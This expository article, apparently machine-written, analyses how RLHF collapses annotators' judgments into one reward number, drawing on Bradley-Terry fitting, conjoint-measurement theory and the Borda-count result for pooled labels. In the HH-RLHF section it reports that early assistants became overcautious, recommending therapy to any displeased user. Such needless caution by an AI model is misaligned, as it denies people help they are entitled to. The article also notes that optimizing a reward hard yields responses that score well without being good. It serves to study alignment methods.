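# Separable and interdependent preferences in RLHF: testing what a single reward hides

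## How annotators' judgments become one reward number

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, today mostly large language models, on people's judgments of what the systems produce. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method to problems that are hard to specify but on which people can still give simple verdicts. A verdict on a chatbot's answer usually takes in several qualities, or dimensions, such as whether the answer does what the user wanted, whether it is true, and whether it could hurt someone. The training algorithm, though, works with a scalar reward, a single number that stands for how good the response is.

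Whether one number can represent annotators' judgments depends partly on how the dimensions of a response interact in people's preferences. Roughly, preferences are separable when a person's ranking on one dimension stays the same whatever the levels of the others, and interdependent when that ranking changes. For example, someone has interdependent preferences if they want more detail in a correct answer but less in a wrong one, because detail makes the error more convincing.

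### From judgment to training

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions and then takes three steps. The standard example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3.

First, annotators judge responses. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and each pair records which of two responses to the prompt ranked higher.

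Second, the developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model modified to take a prompt and a response and output one number instead of text.

Third, the language model writes responses to a further set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model can move from its starting point, because optimizing hard for the score tends to produce responses that score well without being good. No annotator takes part in this step, so if the scores leave out something the annotators cared about, training cannot recover it until somebody collects new labels.

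### Helpful, honest and harmless

The dimensions that come up most often in this literature are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed as aims for an assistant in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). A helpful assistant makes a clear, concise attempt at the task and asks for the details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information, expresses the right amount of uncertainty and does not misrepresent what it knows or can do. A harmless one avoids offensive and discriminatory content, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive advice.

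Their own example of a clash is a request for help with a bomb. Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour has it coming. How do I build a bomb?" Working instructions would be honest and helpful to the user, but could kill the neighbour. "I know nothing about explosives" would be harmless, but a lie if the model does know. Instructions with a deliberate flaw would look helpful and probably hurt nobody, but would be deceptive. A plain refusal would be honest and harmless, but would give the user nothing he asked for. No reply is best on all three dimensions, so anyone who ranks these four has to weigh one dimension against another.

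Whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict depends largely on how they are defined. Askell and colleagues ask the assistant to attempt the task "as long as this isn't harmful". Under that wording, instructions for building a bomb earn no credit for helpfulness, so no conflict arises. They add in an appendix that if withholding a benefit counts as a harm, and suffering harm is never in a person's interest, then helpfulness and harmlessness become one criterion. They kept the two apart for practical reasons. Even with a single criterion, conflicts between people would remain, since what helps the user may injure someone else. These definitions are a problem for anyone testing how preferences over the dimensions interact, because a "helpfulness" rating that already includes a judgment about harm does not measure a separate dimension.

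### From comparisons to scores

A comparison is not a number, so something has to turn thousands of comparisons into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a score $r$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

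When the scores are equal, the chance that A is preferred is one half. If A is one point ahead, the chance is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, which is about 1/1.37, or 0.73. A lead of two points raises it to about 0.88.

Fitting a reward model runs this formula backwards. The developers do not know the scores; they know which response won. For each comparison they compute a loss,

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))}}$$

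and adjust the reward model to make the average loss small. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 73 of them choose A. If the model scores A and B equally, the average loss is 0.69. If it puts A one point ahead, the loss falls to 0.58. If it puts A three points ahead, the loss climbs to 0.86, because such a confident score is costly on the 27 annotators who chose B. The minimum lies almost exactly at a lead of one point, where the formula gives back the 73% that the developers observed.

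Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, and they put it at the average score of the demonstrations their labelers had written.

The gap between two responses' scores also measures how reliably one beats the other, not how much better it is. Response A could win 73 of 100 comparisons because everyone finds it slightly better but sometimes chooses B by mistake, or because 73 people strongly prefer A and 27 strongly prefer B. The fitted scores would be identical. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used the score directly as the reward in training Anthropic's early assistants, and acknowledged that they had no good reason to do so beyond simplicity and earlier practice. They suspected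 that penalizing bad responses more heavily might work better.

### Who does the weighing

The formula does not include the dimensions. Someone has usually merged them before a comparison reaches the reward model, producing a bundled label, which doesn't show how each dimension contributed. There are three common ways to produce one.

**Overall judgment.** The annotator weighs everything and reports only which response is better. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer what the user wanted and to consider truthfulness and possible harm, using written instructions and their own judgment. When these criteria conflicted, labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user in the training data that the reward model learned from. In the final evaluations, they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness instead, "since this is what we really care about".

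A preference label doesn't record the reason for the choice. If one annotator picks a response for its accuracy and another picks it for its tone, their labels are the same. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but we can't tell from the comparisons alone how much of the remaining disagreement was about the facts and how much was about how to weigh qualities such as accuracy and tone. Decoupled annotation is meant to preserve this information by having annotators judge each dimension while ignoring the others.

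**Averaged ratings.** In this method, the annotator rates each dimension and the designers weigh the ratings with a formula. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built UltraFeedback, a large public dataset, by having OpenAI's model GPT-4, rather than a person, score each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To train their reward model, they took the plain average of the four scores and treated the response with the higher average as the better one.

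An equal-weight average of UltraFeedback's four scores still favors some qualities over others. Its "truthfulness" is about getting the facts right and its "honesty" is about admitting uncertainty, and Askell and colleagues would count both as honesty. Instruction-following and helpfulness both belong under helpfulness. In their terms, the average gives half the weight to helpfulness, half to honesty and none to harmlessness, which GPT-4 did not score. The average also lets a point gained on one aspect offset a point lost on another. A slick answer with dubious facts might get 5 for instruction-following, 5 for helpfulness, 2 for truthfulness and 2 for honesty, an average of 3.5. A plainer answer with 3, 3, 3 and 4 averages 3.25, so the slick answer ranks higher even though nobody judged it to be the better of the two.

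The loss is reversible, since the dataset keeps the four scores and anyone can combine them differently. Cui and colleagues also trained a version of their reward model on a single overall score from GPT-4 instead of the average. On four sets of human comparisons, the version trained on averaged scores predicted people's choices 71.0% of the time and the version trained on overall scores 69.9%. Most of that gap comes from one set, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. The separate ratings may not explain the gap, because GPT-4 scored four responses side by side for the aspects but only one at a time for the overall score, which Cui and colleagues name as a possible cause. More than half of the training pairs for each version also came from other datasets. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which way of weighing is closer to people's preferences.

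**Pooled criteria.** Here, designers merge comparisons made under different instructions into one training set. The best-known example is Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset, which Bai and colleagues collected in two tasks. In both, crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for advice or help with work, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the *more harmful* reply, so training treats the reply they passed over as the better one.

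Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers could also mark how strong a preference was, but Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest marking and treated the rest as equal, so a slight preference could count as much as a strong one. The three rounds of collection produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons in total. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up, describes the two kinds of assistant that resulted: "helpful" models, which learned from the helpfulness comparisons alone, and "HH" models, which learned from both sets.

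No worker in either task had to say how much harm a given amount of help is worth. An overall judgment includes such a trade-off, though the label doesn't show what it was. The HH-RLHF comparisons contain hardly any direct evidence of one, so the balance in the finished model comes from the quantity of each kind of data and from choices in training. Early in the project, the assistants had become so cautious that they would recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly corrected this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning step. The fix was reasonable, but it also means that the engineers set the trade-off between help and harm by adjusting the mix of prompts.

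Pooling the comparisons drops the label for which criterion the annotators applied. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning information that affects the annotators' choices but that the reward model never receives. Using HH-RLHF as a case, they show that pooling can produce scores quite unlike an average of what the annotators value. The context is perhaps only partly hidden in this dataset, since a reward model can often infer from the conversation which instruction applied. An attempt to provoke a model, for example, seldom reads like a request for help with a cover letter. Researchers can also still tell the two subsets apart.

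Real datasets mix these forms. UltraFeedback's reward model learned from averaged scores together with votes from an online community, comparisons of summaries and the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. That half itself combines two dimensions in one judgment, because workers had to choose the more helpful *and honest* reply. Bai and colleagues told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. In its three most confident mistakes on a separate set of test comparisons, Bai and colleagues' reward model scored a polished but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance. Combining helpfulness and honesty in one judgment may not fully explain these mistakes, because researchers had written at least the worst of the examples by hand and the reward model had trained only on machine-written text.

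### Scalar rewards in 2026

As far as outsiders can tell, RLHF still normally uses a single score. In *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying his textbook, Lambert reports that "almost everyone" trains on pairwise rankings, reduced to a winner and a loser for the Bradley-Terry loss. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba, also describes the scalar reward model as typical of RLHF. Neither source gives a count. Jia and colleagues are promoting an alternative, and Lambert notes that companies do RLHF in private.

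RLHF has, however, become a smaller part of training. Developers now train models on mathematics and code largely with automatic checks of whether the answer is right, and use RLHF for matters of style and judgment that have no such check. These matters involve several dimensions almost by definition. Newer methods score a response against a rubric, a written list of criteria, but Jia and colleagues observe that most of these methods finally combine the scores in a weighted sum. Their system compares two responses criterion by criterion and keeps every verdict open to inspection. It then takes a weighted average of the verdicts, because the reinforcement learning algorithm still needs one number for each response.

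Whether the preferences behind a reward number are separable is a different question from whether the number misrepresents them. For example, someone may want detail in correct answers and brevity in wrong ones. A reward model can represent this interdependent preference with a single number, because it takes the whole response as input and the Bradley-Terry formula allows it to score detail up in correct answers and down in wrong ones. Averaging separate ratings for detail and correctness would lose that dependence. Meanwhile, two annotators whose preferences are entirely separable, but who weigh candour against kindness differently, can leave a reward model with scores that fit neither of them.

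## What makes preferences separable or interdependent

The exact definition of separability comes from conjoint measurement, a theory that economists and psychologists developed in the early 1960s to measure judgments about things with several qualities. The theory needs only a person's preferences between pairs of options, not ratings, so it suits the comparisons that RLHF collects. It is also relevant to any method that scores dimensions separately and adds the scores. Fishburn (1965) pointed out in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* that most procedures for rating people or products on several criteria rely, often implicitly, on independence among the criteria for their validity.

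### Preferential independence

Suppose every response has a level on each of $n$ dimensions, and let $x \succsim y$ mean that a person finds response $x$ at least as good as response $y$. The theory assumes that the person can compare any two responses and that the comparisons are transitive, so anyone who prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $w$ also prefers $x$ to $w$.

Now take one dimension, or a group of them, and call it $J$. Write $(x_J, z)$ for a response with levels $x_J$ on that group and levels $z$ on everything else. The group $J$ is preferentially independent of the other dimensions if, for all levels,

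$$(x_J, z) \succsim (y_J, z) \iff (x_J, z') \succsim (y_J, z')$$

Preferential independence of $J$ means that the ranking of options on $J$ stays the same whatever common level $z$ the other dimensions are fixed at. Changing $z$ may make a preference stronger or weaker, but it may not reverse it or turn it into a tie.

Preferences are separable, or mutually preferentially independent, when every group of dimensions is preferentially independent of the remaining dimensions. They are interdependent when at least one group is not.

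Consider a rater who judges answers on detail and accuracy and ranks four of them, from best to worst, as follows:

1. detailed and accurate
2. vague and accurate
3. vague and fabricated
4. detailed and fabricated

If a rater prefers detail in accurate answers and vagueness in fabricated ones, detail is not preferentially independent of accuracy. But accuracy is preferentially independent of detail if the rater prefers the accurate answer whether both answers are detailed or both are vague. Independence can therefore hold in only one direction, and a researcher who checks only whether raters always prefer accuracy would miss that their preference for detail depends on it.

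With three or more dimensions, separability has to be checked for groups of dimensions as well as for each one. For example, a rater might always want more helpfulness, more honesty and less harm, whatever the other levels. This rater will give up some honesty for more help when two responses are both harmless, but not when both are somewhat harmful, because misleading someone about a risky matter seems worse. Each dimension passes the test alone, but helpfulness and honesty fail it as a pair because the rater's ranking of their combinations changes with the level of harm. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to the theory for decision analysts, call the one-at-a-time version "weak independence" and note that it does not imply the full condition.

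### Additive representation

Preferences have an additive representation when some function $v_i$ for each dimension makes the sum reproduce the order:

$$x \succsim y \iff \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(x_i) \ge \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(y_i)$$

Any preferences with an additive representation are separable, because if two responses share their levels on some dimensions, those dimensions add the same amount to both sums and cancel. No additive score can fit the rater above, who ranks "detailed and accurate" over "vague and accurate" but "vague and fabricated" over "detailed and fabricated". The first ranking requires $v(\text{detailed}) > v(\text{vague})$, and the second requires the opposite.

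A weighted average is only one kind of additive representation. UltraFeedback's plain average of four ratings uses $v_i(x_i) = x_i/4$ for each aspect, so a rise in truthfulness from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 4 to 5. Someone might care a great deal about the first rise and little about the second. Their $v_i$ would then be curved, and their preferences could be separable even though no weighted average represents them. A poor fit from a weighted average is therefore not by itself evidence of interdependence. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a "common but critical mistake" to confuse the additive model with a weighted average and to ask people which dimension is "more important". In the additive model, a dimension's importance depends on how far $v_i$ rises between particular levels, so people can't answer that question unless the levels are specified.

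### When separable preferences can be added up

Additive preferences are always separable, but the converse needs more conditions. *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (Debreu, 1959) proves the classic result, which covers preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous, over dimensions whose levels form a continuum. If at least three dimensions affect the preferences, and every group of dimensions is preferentially independent of the rest, then an additive representation exists. The $v_i$ are unique up to multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding a constant to each.

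Separability covers six groups of dimensions when the dimensions are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and fourteen when a fourth is added. A theorem that W. M. Gorman published in 1968 reduces the number of groups that need to be checked. Keeney (1976) restates it in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*. Suppose two groups of dimensions overlap, neither contains the other, and each is preferentially independent of its complement. Then their union, their intersection, the part of each that lies outside the other, and those two parts taken together are also preferentially independent.

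Two checks are enough to establish that preferences over helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are fully separable. The first tests whether the order over combinations of helpfulness and honesty stays the same at every level of harmlessness. The second tests whether the order over combinations of honesty and harmlessness stays the same at every level of helpfulness. If both hold, Gorman's theorem implies that each single dimension and the remaining pair are separable too. This shortcut requires strict independence. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives counterexamples for a weaker kind, in which, roughly, an order may be replaced by ties at some levels of the other dimensions but never reverses.

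Several of the conditions are awkward for chatbot responses:

- **Every combination of levels has to be possible.** Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that the theorems cover only the full set of combinations and that results for partial sets are hard to obtain. For a request to build a bomb, no response is both fully helpful to the user and harmless.
- **The levels have to be fine enough to balance one another.** It must be possible to adjust a dimension until two responses tie exactly. Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components*, shows that independence across three dimensions is no longer sufficient if only two of them can be adjusted in this way. A yes-or-no dimension, such as whether the response is a refusal, may not count as the third dimension that Debreu's theorem needs.
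- **Continuity is not as innocent as it looks.** No observation can refute it alone, but Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, points out that it can have empirical consequences in combination with the other conditions, and that it is usually unclear what those are.

### Two dimensions and double cancellation

When only two dimensions matter, separability does not guarantee an additive representation, even if both dimensions vary continuously. The procedure for building the scores, which Bouyssou and Pirlot compare to measuring length with copies of a standard rod, shows why.

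We start from a response with helpfulness 0 and honesty 0, choose some improvement in honesty as the unit, and call the improved level honesty 1. Helpfulness 1 is the level reached by the improvement in helpfulness that the rater finds exactly as good, so the responses (1, 0) and (0, 1), written as (helpfulness, honesty), tie. We then define helpfulness 2 and honesty 2 as the levels at which (2, 0) and (0, 2) each tie with (1, 1). Continuing like this gives a grid on which each level has a number.

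For the numbers to work as an additive score, any two responses with the same total must tie. The procedure guarantees this up to a total of 2. At a total of 3, it makes (3, 0) tie with (2, 1) and (0, 3) tie with (1, 2), but nothing so far makes (2, 1) tie with (1, 2). That tie requires an extra assumption, the Thomsen condition. For these levels, the condition requires that if (1, 0) ties with (0, 1) and (2, 0) ties with (0, 2), then (2, 1) ties with (1, 2). Wakker proves that for two continuous dimensions, a continuous, separable order has an additive representation exactly when it satisfies the Thomsen condition.

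Bouyssou and Pirlot offer a heuristic explanation of why the extra condition needed with two dimensions is unnecessary with three. With two dimensions, separability restricts only the order on each dimension. With three, it also requires that trade-offs between any two dimensions stay the same whatever the level of the third, which is much more restrictive.

Exact ties are rare in real comparisons, so a version for ordinary preferences is more useful. It is called double cancellation. For any levels $a, b, c$ of one dimension and $p, q, r$ of the other,

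$$(a,q) \succsim (b,p) \ \text{ and } \ (b,r) \succsim (c,q) \ \Longrightarrow \ (a,r) \succsim (c,p)$$

The name comes from the proof that every additive score satisfies the condition. If we write the two premises as inequalities between sums and add them, $v_1(b)$ and $v_2(q)$ appear on both sides and cancel, leaving the conclusion.

The following table gives a rater's ranking of nine responses, from 1 for the worst to 9 for the best.

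| | Low honesty | Medium honesty | High honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low helpfulness** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Medium helpfulness** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **High helpfulness** | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so more honesty is always better, and so is more helpfulness. Each dimension is therefore preferentially independent of the other, but the preferences have no additive representation. Low helpfulness with medium honesty (3) beats medium helpfulness with low honesty (2), so in an additive score, the step from low to medium must add more for honesty than for helpfulness. Medium helpfulness with high honesty (8) beats high helpfulness with medium honesty (7), so the step from medium to high must also add more for honesty. Moving from low to high would then add more for honesty too, and low helpfulness with high honesty would beat high helpfulness with low honesty.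 But the rater ranks the first combination (4) below the second (5).

These preferences are separable, but no sum of a helpfulness score and an honesty score can reproduce them. A scalar reward can, because the numbers in the table are a scalar reward.

A failure of double cancellation can appear only when each dimension has at least three levels, so an experiment with only good and bad versions of each quality cannot detect one. Larger tables can also violate longer conditions of the same kind. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that no finite list of such conditions is enough for every finite set of options. This matters less in practice because each observed preference is a linear inequality in the unknown values $v_i(x_i)$, and linear programming, a standard technique, can determine whether any values satisfy all the inequalities. Four dimensions with five levels each give only twenty unknowns.

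### Interactions that a change of scale removes

People who analyse ratings usually look for an interaction, meaning that the measured effect of one dimension changes with the level of another. An interaction is not the same as interdependence. Suppose a rater scores four responses like this:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpful** | 9 | 2 |
| **Unhelpful** | 4 | 1 |

Helpfulness adds 5 points when the response is harmless and 1 point when it is harmful, so the interaction is 5 − 1 = 4. This interaction does not by itself show that the value of helpfulness depends on harmlessness, because a different scoring can remove it without changing the ranking. If helpfulness adds 1 point and harmlessness adds 2, the four responses score 3, 2, 1 and 0, in the same order as before and with no interaction.

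A preference comparison reveals only the order of the responses. As Bouyssou and Pirlot explain, any increasing transformation of a score represents the same order equally well, so 9, 4, 2, 1 and 3, 2, 1, 0 describe the same preferences. The interaction of 4 in the first set could come from how the rater uses the scale, for instance if they keep high marks for responses with no faults.

Some interactions remain under every change of scale. If the more helpful of the two harmful responses were the worse one, no increasing transformation could make it better. With two levels on each dimension and no ties, reversals like this are the only such interactions.

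Bradley-Terry scores complicate the matter because the differences between them determine choice probabilities. If 9, 4, 2 and 1 were fitted scores, annotators would choose the helpful response over the unhelpful one about 99% of the time when both were harmless, and 73% of the time when both were harmful. The additive scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 would predict 73% in both cases. The interaction would then reflect a real difference in how consistently people choose, but it would not be interdependence, since most people would choose the helpful response either way. An additive reward could reproduce every majority preference in the data and still get the percentages wrong.

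### Utility independence

The scale also matters because a language model's responses vary, and the reinforcement learning step raises their *average* reward. This makes the average reward the measure of how good a gamble between responses is. Two sets of scores can put individual responses in the same order but put gambles in a different order. For example, one model might always give an unhelpful, harmless reply, while another gives the best of the four responses half the time and the worst half the time. If the responses score 9, 4, 2 and 1, the second model has the higher average, 5 against 4, but if they score 3, 2, 1 and 0, it has the lower average, 1.5 against 2.

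Keeney's paper is about utility independence, a condition on preferences between lotteries. A group of dimensions is utility independent if a person's preferences between lotteries over its levels do not depend on the fixed levels of the other dimensions. Utility independence implies preferential independence, since a certain outcome is a lottery with one prize, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a person might always prefer more helpfulness to less, but accept a risky mix of very helpful and useless answers on harmless topics and insist on a reliably middling answer on dangerous ones.

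If each of two dimensions is utility independent of the other, and the utility of the worst levels is set at zero, the utility has the form

$$u(x_1, x_2) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + k\,u_1(x_1)\,u_2(x_2)$$

When $k = 0$, $u$ is the sum of $u_1$ and $u_2$. Otherwise the form is called multiplicative, because $1 + ku$ equals the product of $1 + ku_1$ and $1 + ku_2$. Suppose the ratings 9, 4, 2 and 1 were true utilities. Subtracting 1 from each to set the worst at zero gives 8, 3, 1 and 0. Helpfulness alone is worth 1 and harmlessness alone is worth 3, but both together are worth 8, which is more than the sum of their separate values, so $k$ has to be 4/3.

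Even so, the multiplicative form describes separable preferences. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that taking logarithms turns a product of positive factors into a sum without changing the order. Multiplying a positive helpfulness score by a positive harmlessness score, instead of adding them, therefore changes how the reward treats gambles but does not allow a preference on one score to reverse depending on the other.

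### Dependence that comes from the instructions

Annotators' labels also reflect their guidelines, which can introduce dependence that the annotators might not show otherwise. For *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024), a study of reward model quality, three postgraduates compared responses under a rule that counted helpfulness only when both responses were harmless. The rule favored a harmless response over a harmful one, the less harmful of two harmful responses, and the more helpful of two harmless ones.

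Under this rule, helpfulness decides between two harmless responses but doesn't count between two harmful ones, so two equally harmful responses would tie even if one was far more helpful. Taken literally, the rule makes the value of helpfulness depend on harmlessness. No additive score fits it, because the score would have to give helpfulness both a positive value and no value.

This dependence is milder than the reversal for detail and accuracy, since the preference for helpfulness disappears but doesn't reverse. It also depends on how annotators compared equally harmful responses that differed in helpfulness, which the guideline doesn't settle. Annotators were to turn to accuracy, completeness and fluency when two responses were about equal in both harmlessness and helpfulness. If they chose the more helpful of two equally harmful responses, there would be no dependence. The labels would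 then rank responses by harm first and use helpfulness to break ties, and on a finite scale that ranking can be written as a sum with a large enough weight on harm. For example, with three levels of harm and helpfulness rated from 1 to 5, subtracting 10 points per level of harm would give the same ranking. If they chose the less helpful response, on the grounds that competent help with something harmful is worse, the preference would fully reverse.

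The tie-breaking version shows that an absolute priority is not in itself a form of interdependence. Someone who would never accept any harm in exchange for any amount of help can still rank helpfulness in the same way at every level of harm. (Over a continuum of levels, such a priority violates Debreu's continuity condition, and no numerical score can represent it at all.)

To clean the HH-RLHF dataset in the same study, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between responses again under a different rule. GPT-4 was told to make no choice if both responses were harmful and otherwise to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally. A slightly harmful but very useful response could therefore beat a harmless, useless one, which the annotators' guideline never allows. The cleaning also removed comparisons in which the preferred response was toxic, 903 of the 2,307 in the harmlessness test set. The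 cleaned data therefore lacks many of the comparisons that could show how helpfulness affects preferences between harmful responses.

The choice of dimensions can create or remove dependence. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish, and report that many authors attribute such failures of independence to a poor choice of dimensions. The detail and accuracy example supports this view. If we replace its two dimensions with "amount of true detail" and "amount of false detail", the rater wants more of the first and less of the second. A sum then reproduces the ranking, with scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2.

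Preferences are separable or interdependent only relative to a list of dimensions. Interdependence is still real, though. Someone has to know about it before they can redefine the dimensions to remove it, and annotators have to be able to judge the new dimensions. Measuring the amount of false detail, for example, requires fact-checking.

### Correlation, disagreement and shared representations

Preferences can be separable even when ratings rise and fall together, annotators disagree, or a reward model uses the same internal features for several dimensions. Each of these findings can be mistaken for interdependence.

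Correlated ratings may only reflect which responses are in the dataset. If stronger language models write both more accurately and more fluently, and annotators rate responses from strong and weak models, ratings of accuracy and fluency will correlate even if every annotator judges by a simple sum of the two. Preferences can also be interdependent when the dimensions are uncorrelated. If the rater from the earlier example saw equal numbers of all four combinations of detail and accuracy, the two dimensions would have zero correlation, but the preference for detail would still reverse. Correlation describes how often levels occur together, or how raters perceive them, whereas interdependence concerns how a person ranks responses once the levels are fixed.

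Disagreement between annotators can produce a false reversal. Suppose Ana always prefers detailed answers and Ben always prefers short ones, whether or not the answers are accurate. Both have separable preferences. If Ana happens to label mostly accurate answers and Ben mostly fabricated ones, the pooled labels will favour detail in accurate answers and brevity in fabricated ones, as an interdependent rater would. Because the annotator's identity is a hidden context, a reward model trained on these labels would learn a dependence that neither person has. The false reversal could not arise if both annotators labelled every pair, because each would vote the same way at both levels of accuracy. Interdependence can also occur without disagreement, since all the annotators could give the same interdependent ranking of detail and accuracy.

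Overlapping representations are a property of the reward model's internal workings. Take a toy reward model with two internal features, one equal to helpfulness plus harmlessness, $h + s$, and the other to helpfulness minus harmlessness, $h - s$. Both features respond to both dimensions, so the overlap is complete. If the model computes its reward as 1.5 times the first feature plus 0.5 times the other, the result is

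$$1.5(h + s) + 0.5(h - s) = 2h + s$$

which is a plain weighted sum. A model could equally keep one feature for detail and another for accuracy, with no overlap at all, and combine them in its last step so that detail raises the reward of accurate answers and lowers that of fabricated ones. Evidence that a reward model uses the same neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness therefore leaves open whether its scores treat the two as separable. To find out, one has to vary each dimension while holding the other fixed and see whether the order of the scores changes.

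## When a single reward number misrepresents preferences

A single number can represent someone's preferences even when they depend on several dimensions. If a person can rank all the responses in a finite set, perhaps with ties, we can score each response by counting the responses in the set that the person ranks no higher than it. When the person prefers $x$ to $y$, every response ranked no higher than $y$ is also ranked no higher than $x$, by transitivity. The count for $x$ also includes $x$ itself, which the count for $y$ does not, so $x$ gets the higher score.

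The rater who wants detail in accurate answers and vagueness in fabricated ones has interdependent preferences, and this method scores the four answers 4, 3, 2 and 1. The method requires only that preferences be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two responses, and transitive. It works regardless of how many dimensions the person considered or how those dimensions interact.

A single score can represent an annotator's overall preference even when the dimensions behind it conflict. Working instructions for a bomb are more helpful to the user than a refusal, but the refusal is more harmless. An annotator who weighs both dimensions and prefers the refusal has one overall order, and a score can match it. The same score cannot also reproduce the separate orders for helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*,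 Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) correctly make this point about helpfulness, factuality and safety, but they go too far in concluding that pairwise comparisons "cannot represent preference distributions that depend on multiple, potentially competing objectives".

A single score loses the separate ranking on each dimension, so nobody can later change the dimensions' weights without new labels. Sun and colleagues propose a method that keeps a distribution of preferences for each dimension and mixes them with adjustable weights. With this method, one 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.3% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 58.4% under ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so the gain provides little evidence about which preferences a single score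 can represent.

A single reward number can misrepresent preferences when the comparisons do not come from one complete and transitive order, or when training depends on something the order leaves out.

### Pooled criteria and the Borda count

When developers pool helpfulness labels with harmlessness labels, the comparisons come from two orders, and the reward model has to merge them somehow. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry fitting merges them by Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of winning against a response drawn at random. For $N$ responses,

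$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

where $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$, and a response's comparison with itself counts as one half. The theorem assumes that every pair comes up equally often, that there are unlimited comparisons, and that the reward model can give each response any score independently of the others. Under these conditions, the fitted score of $a$ is higher than that of $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count.

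Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. The Bradley-Terry loss reaches its minimum when no small change to any one score would reduce it. For each response $a$, that condition works out to

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. The left side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for $a$, and the right side is the number it actually gets, counting one comparison with each response. The fit therefore matches each response's total wins, though not necessarily its result against any particular opponent. Every response faces the same list of scores, so one increasing function turns each score $r(a)$ into the corresponding total. A higher total then means a higher score, which is the theorem.

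Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and to Bradley and Terry. The older versions assumed that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The theorem matters for RLHF because the ranking by Borda count holds even when choices do not follow that model.

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the model can give a full, harmful answer (A), a safe but partial answer (B), or a bare refusal (C). Annotators judge 60% of the comparisons by helpfulness and 40% by harmlessness. The table shows each response's utility (how good it is) on each criterion, its average utility weighted 60 to 40, and its Borda count.

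| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full harmful answer | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| B: safe partial answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| C: bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.43 |

B is nearly the best response on both criteria and has by far the highest expected utility. But A beats B in 60% of comparisons, because every helpfulness label favours A even though it is only slightly more helpful. A also beats C in 60% of comparisons and comes first on Borda count. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C, and training on them would push the language model towards A, the harmful answer.

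No mix of labels puts B alone in first place. A comes first if more than half of the labels are about helpfulness, C comes first if fewer than half are, and all three tie at exactly half. But B has the highest expected utility whenever the helpfulness share is between 10% and 90%.

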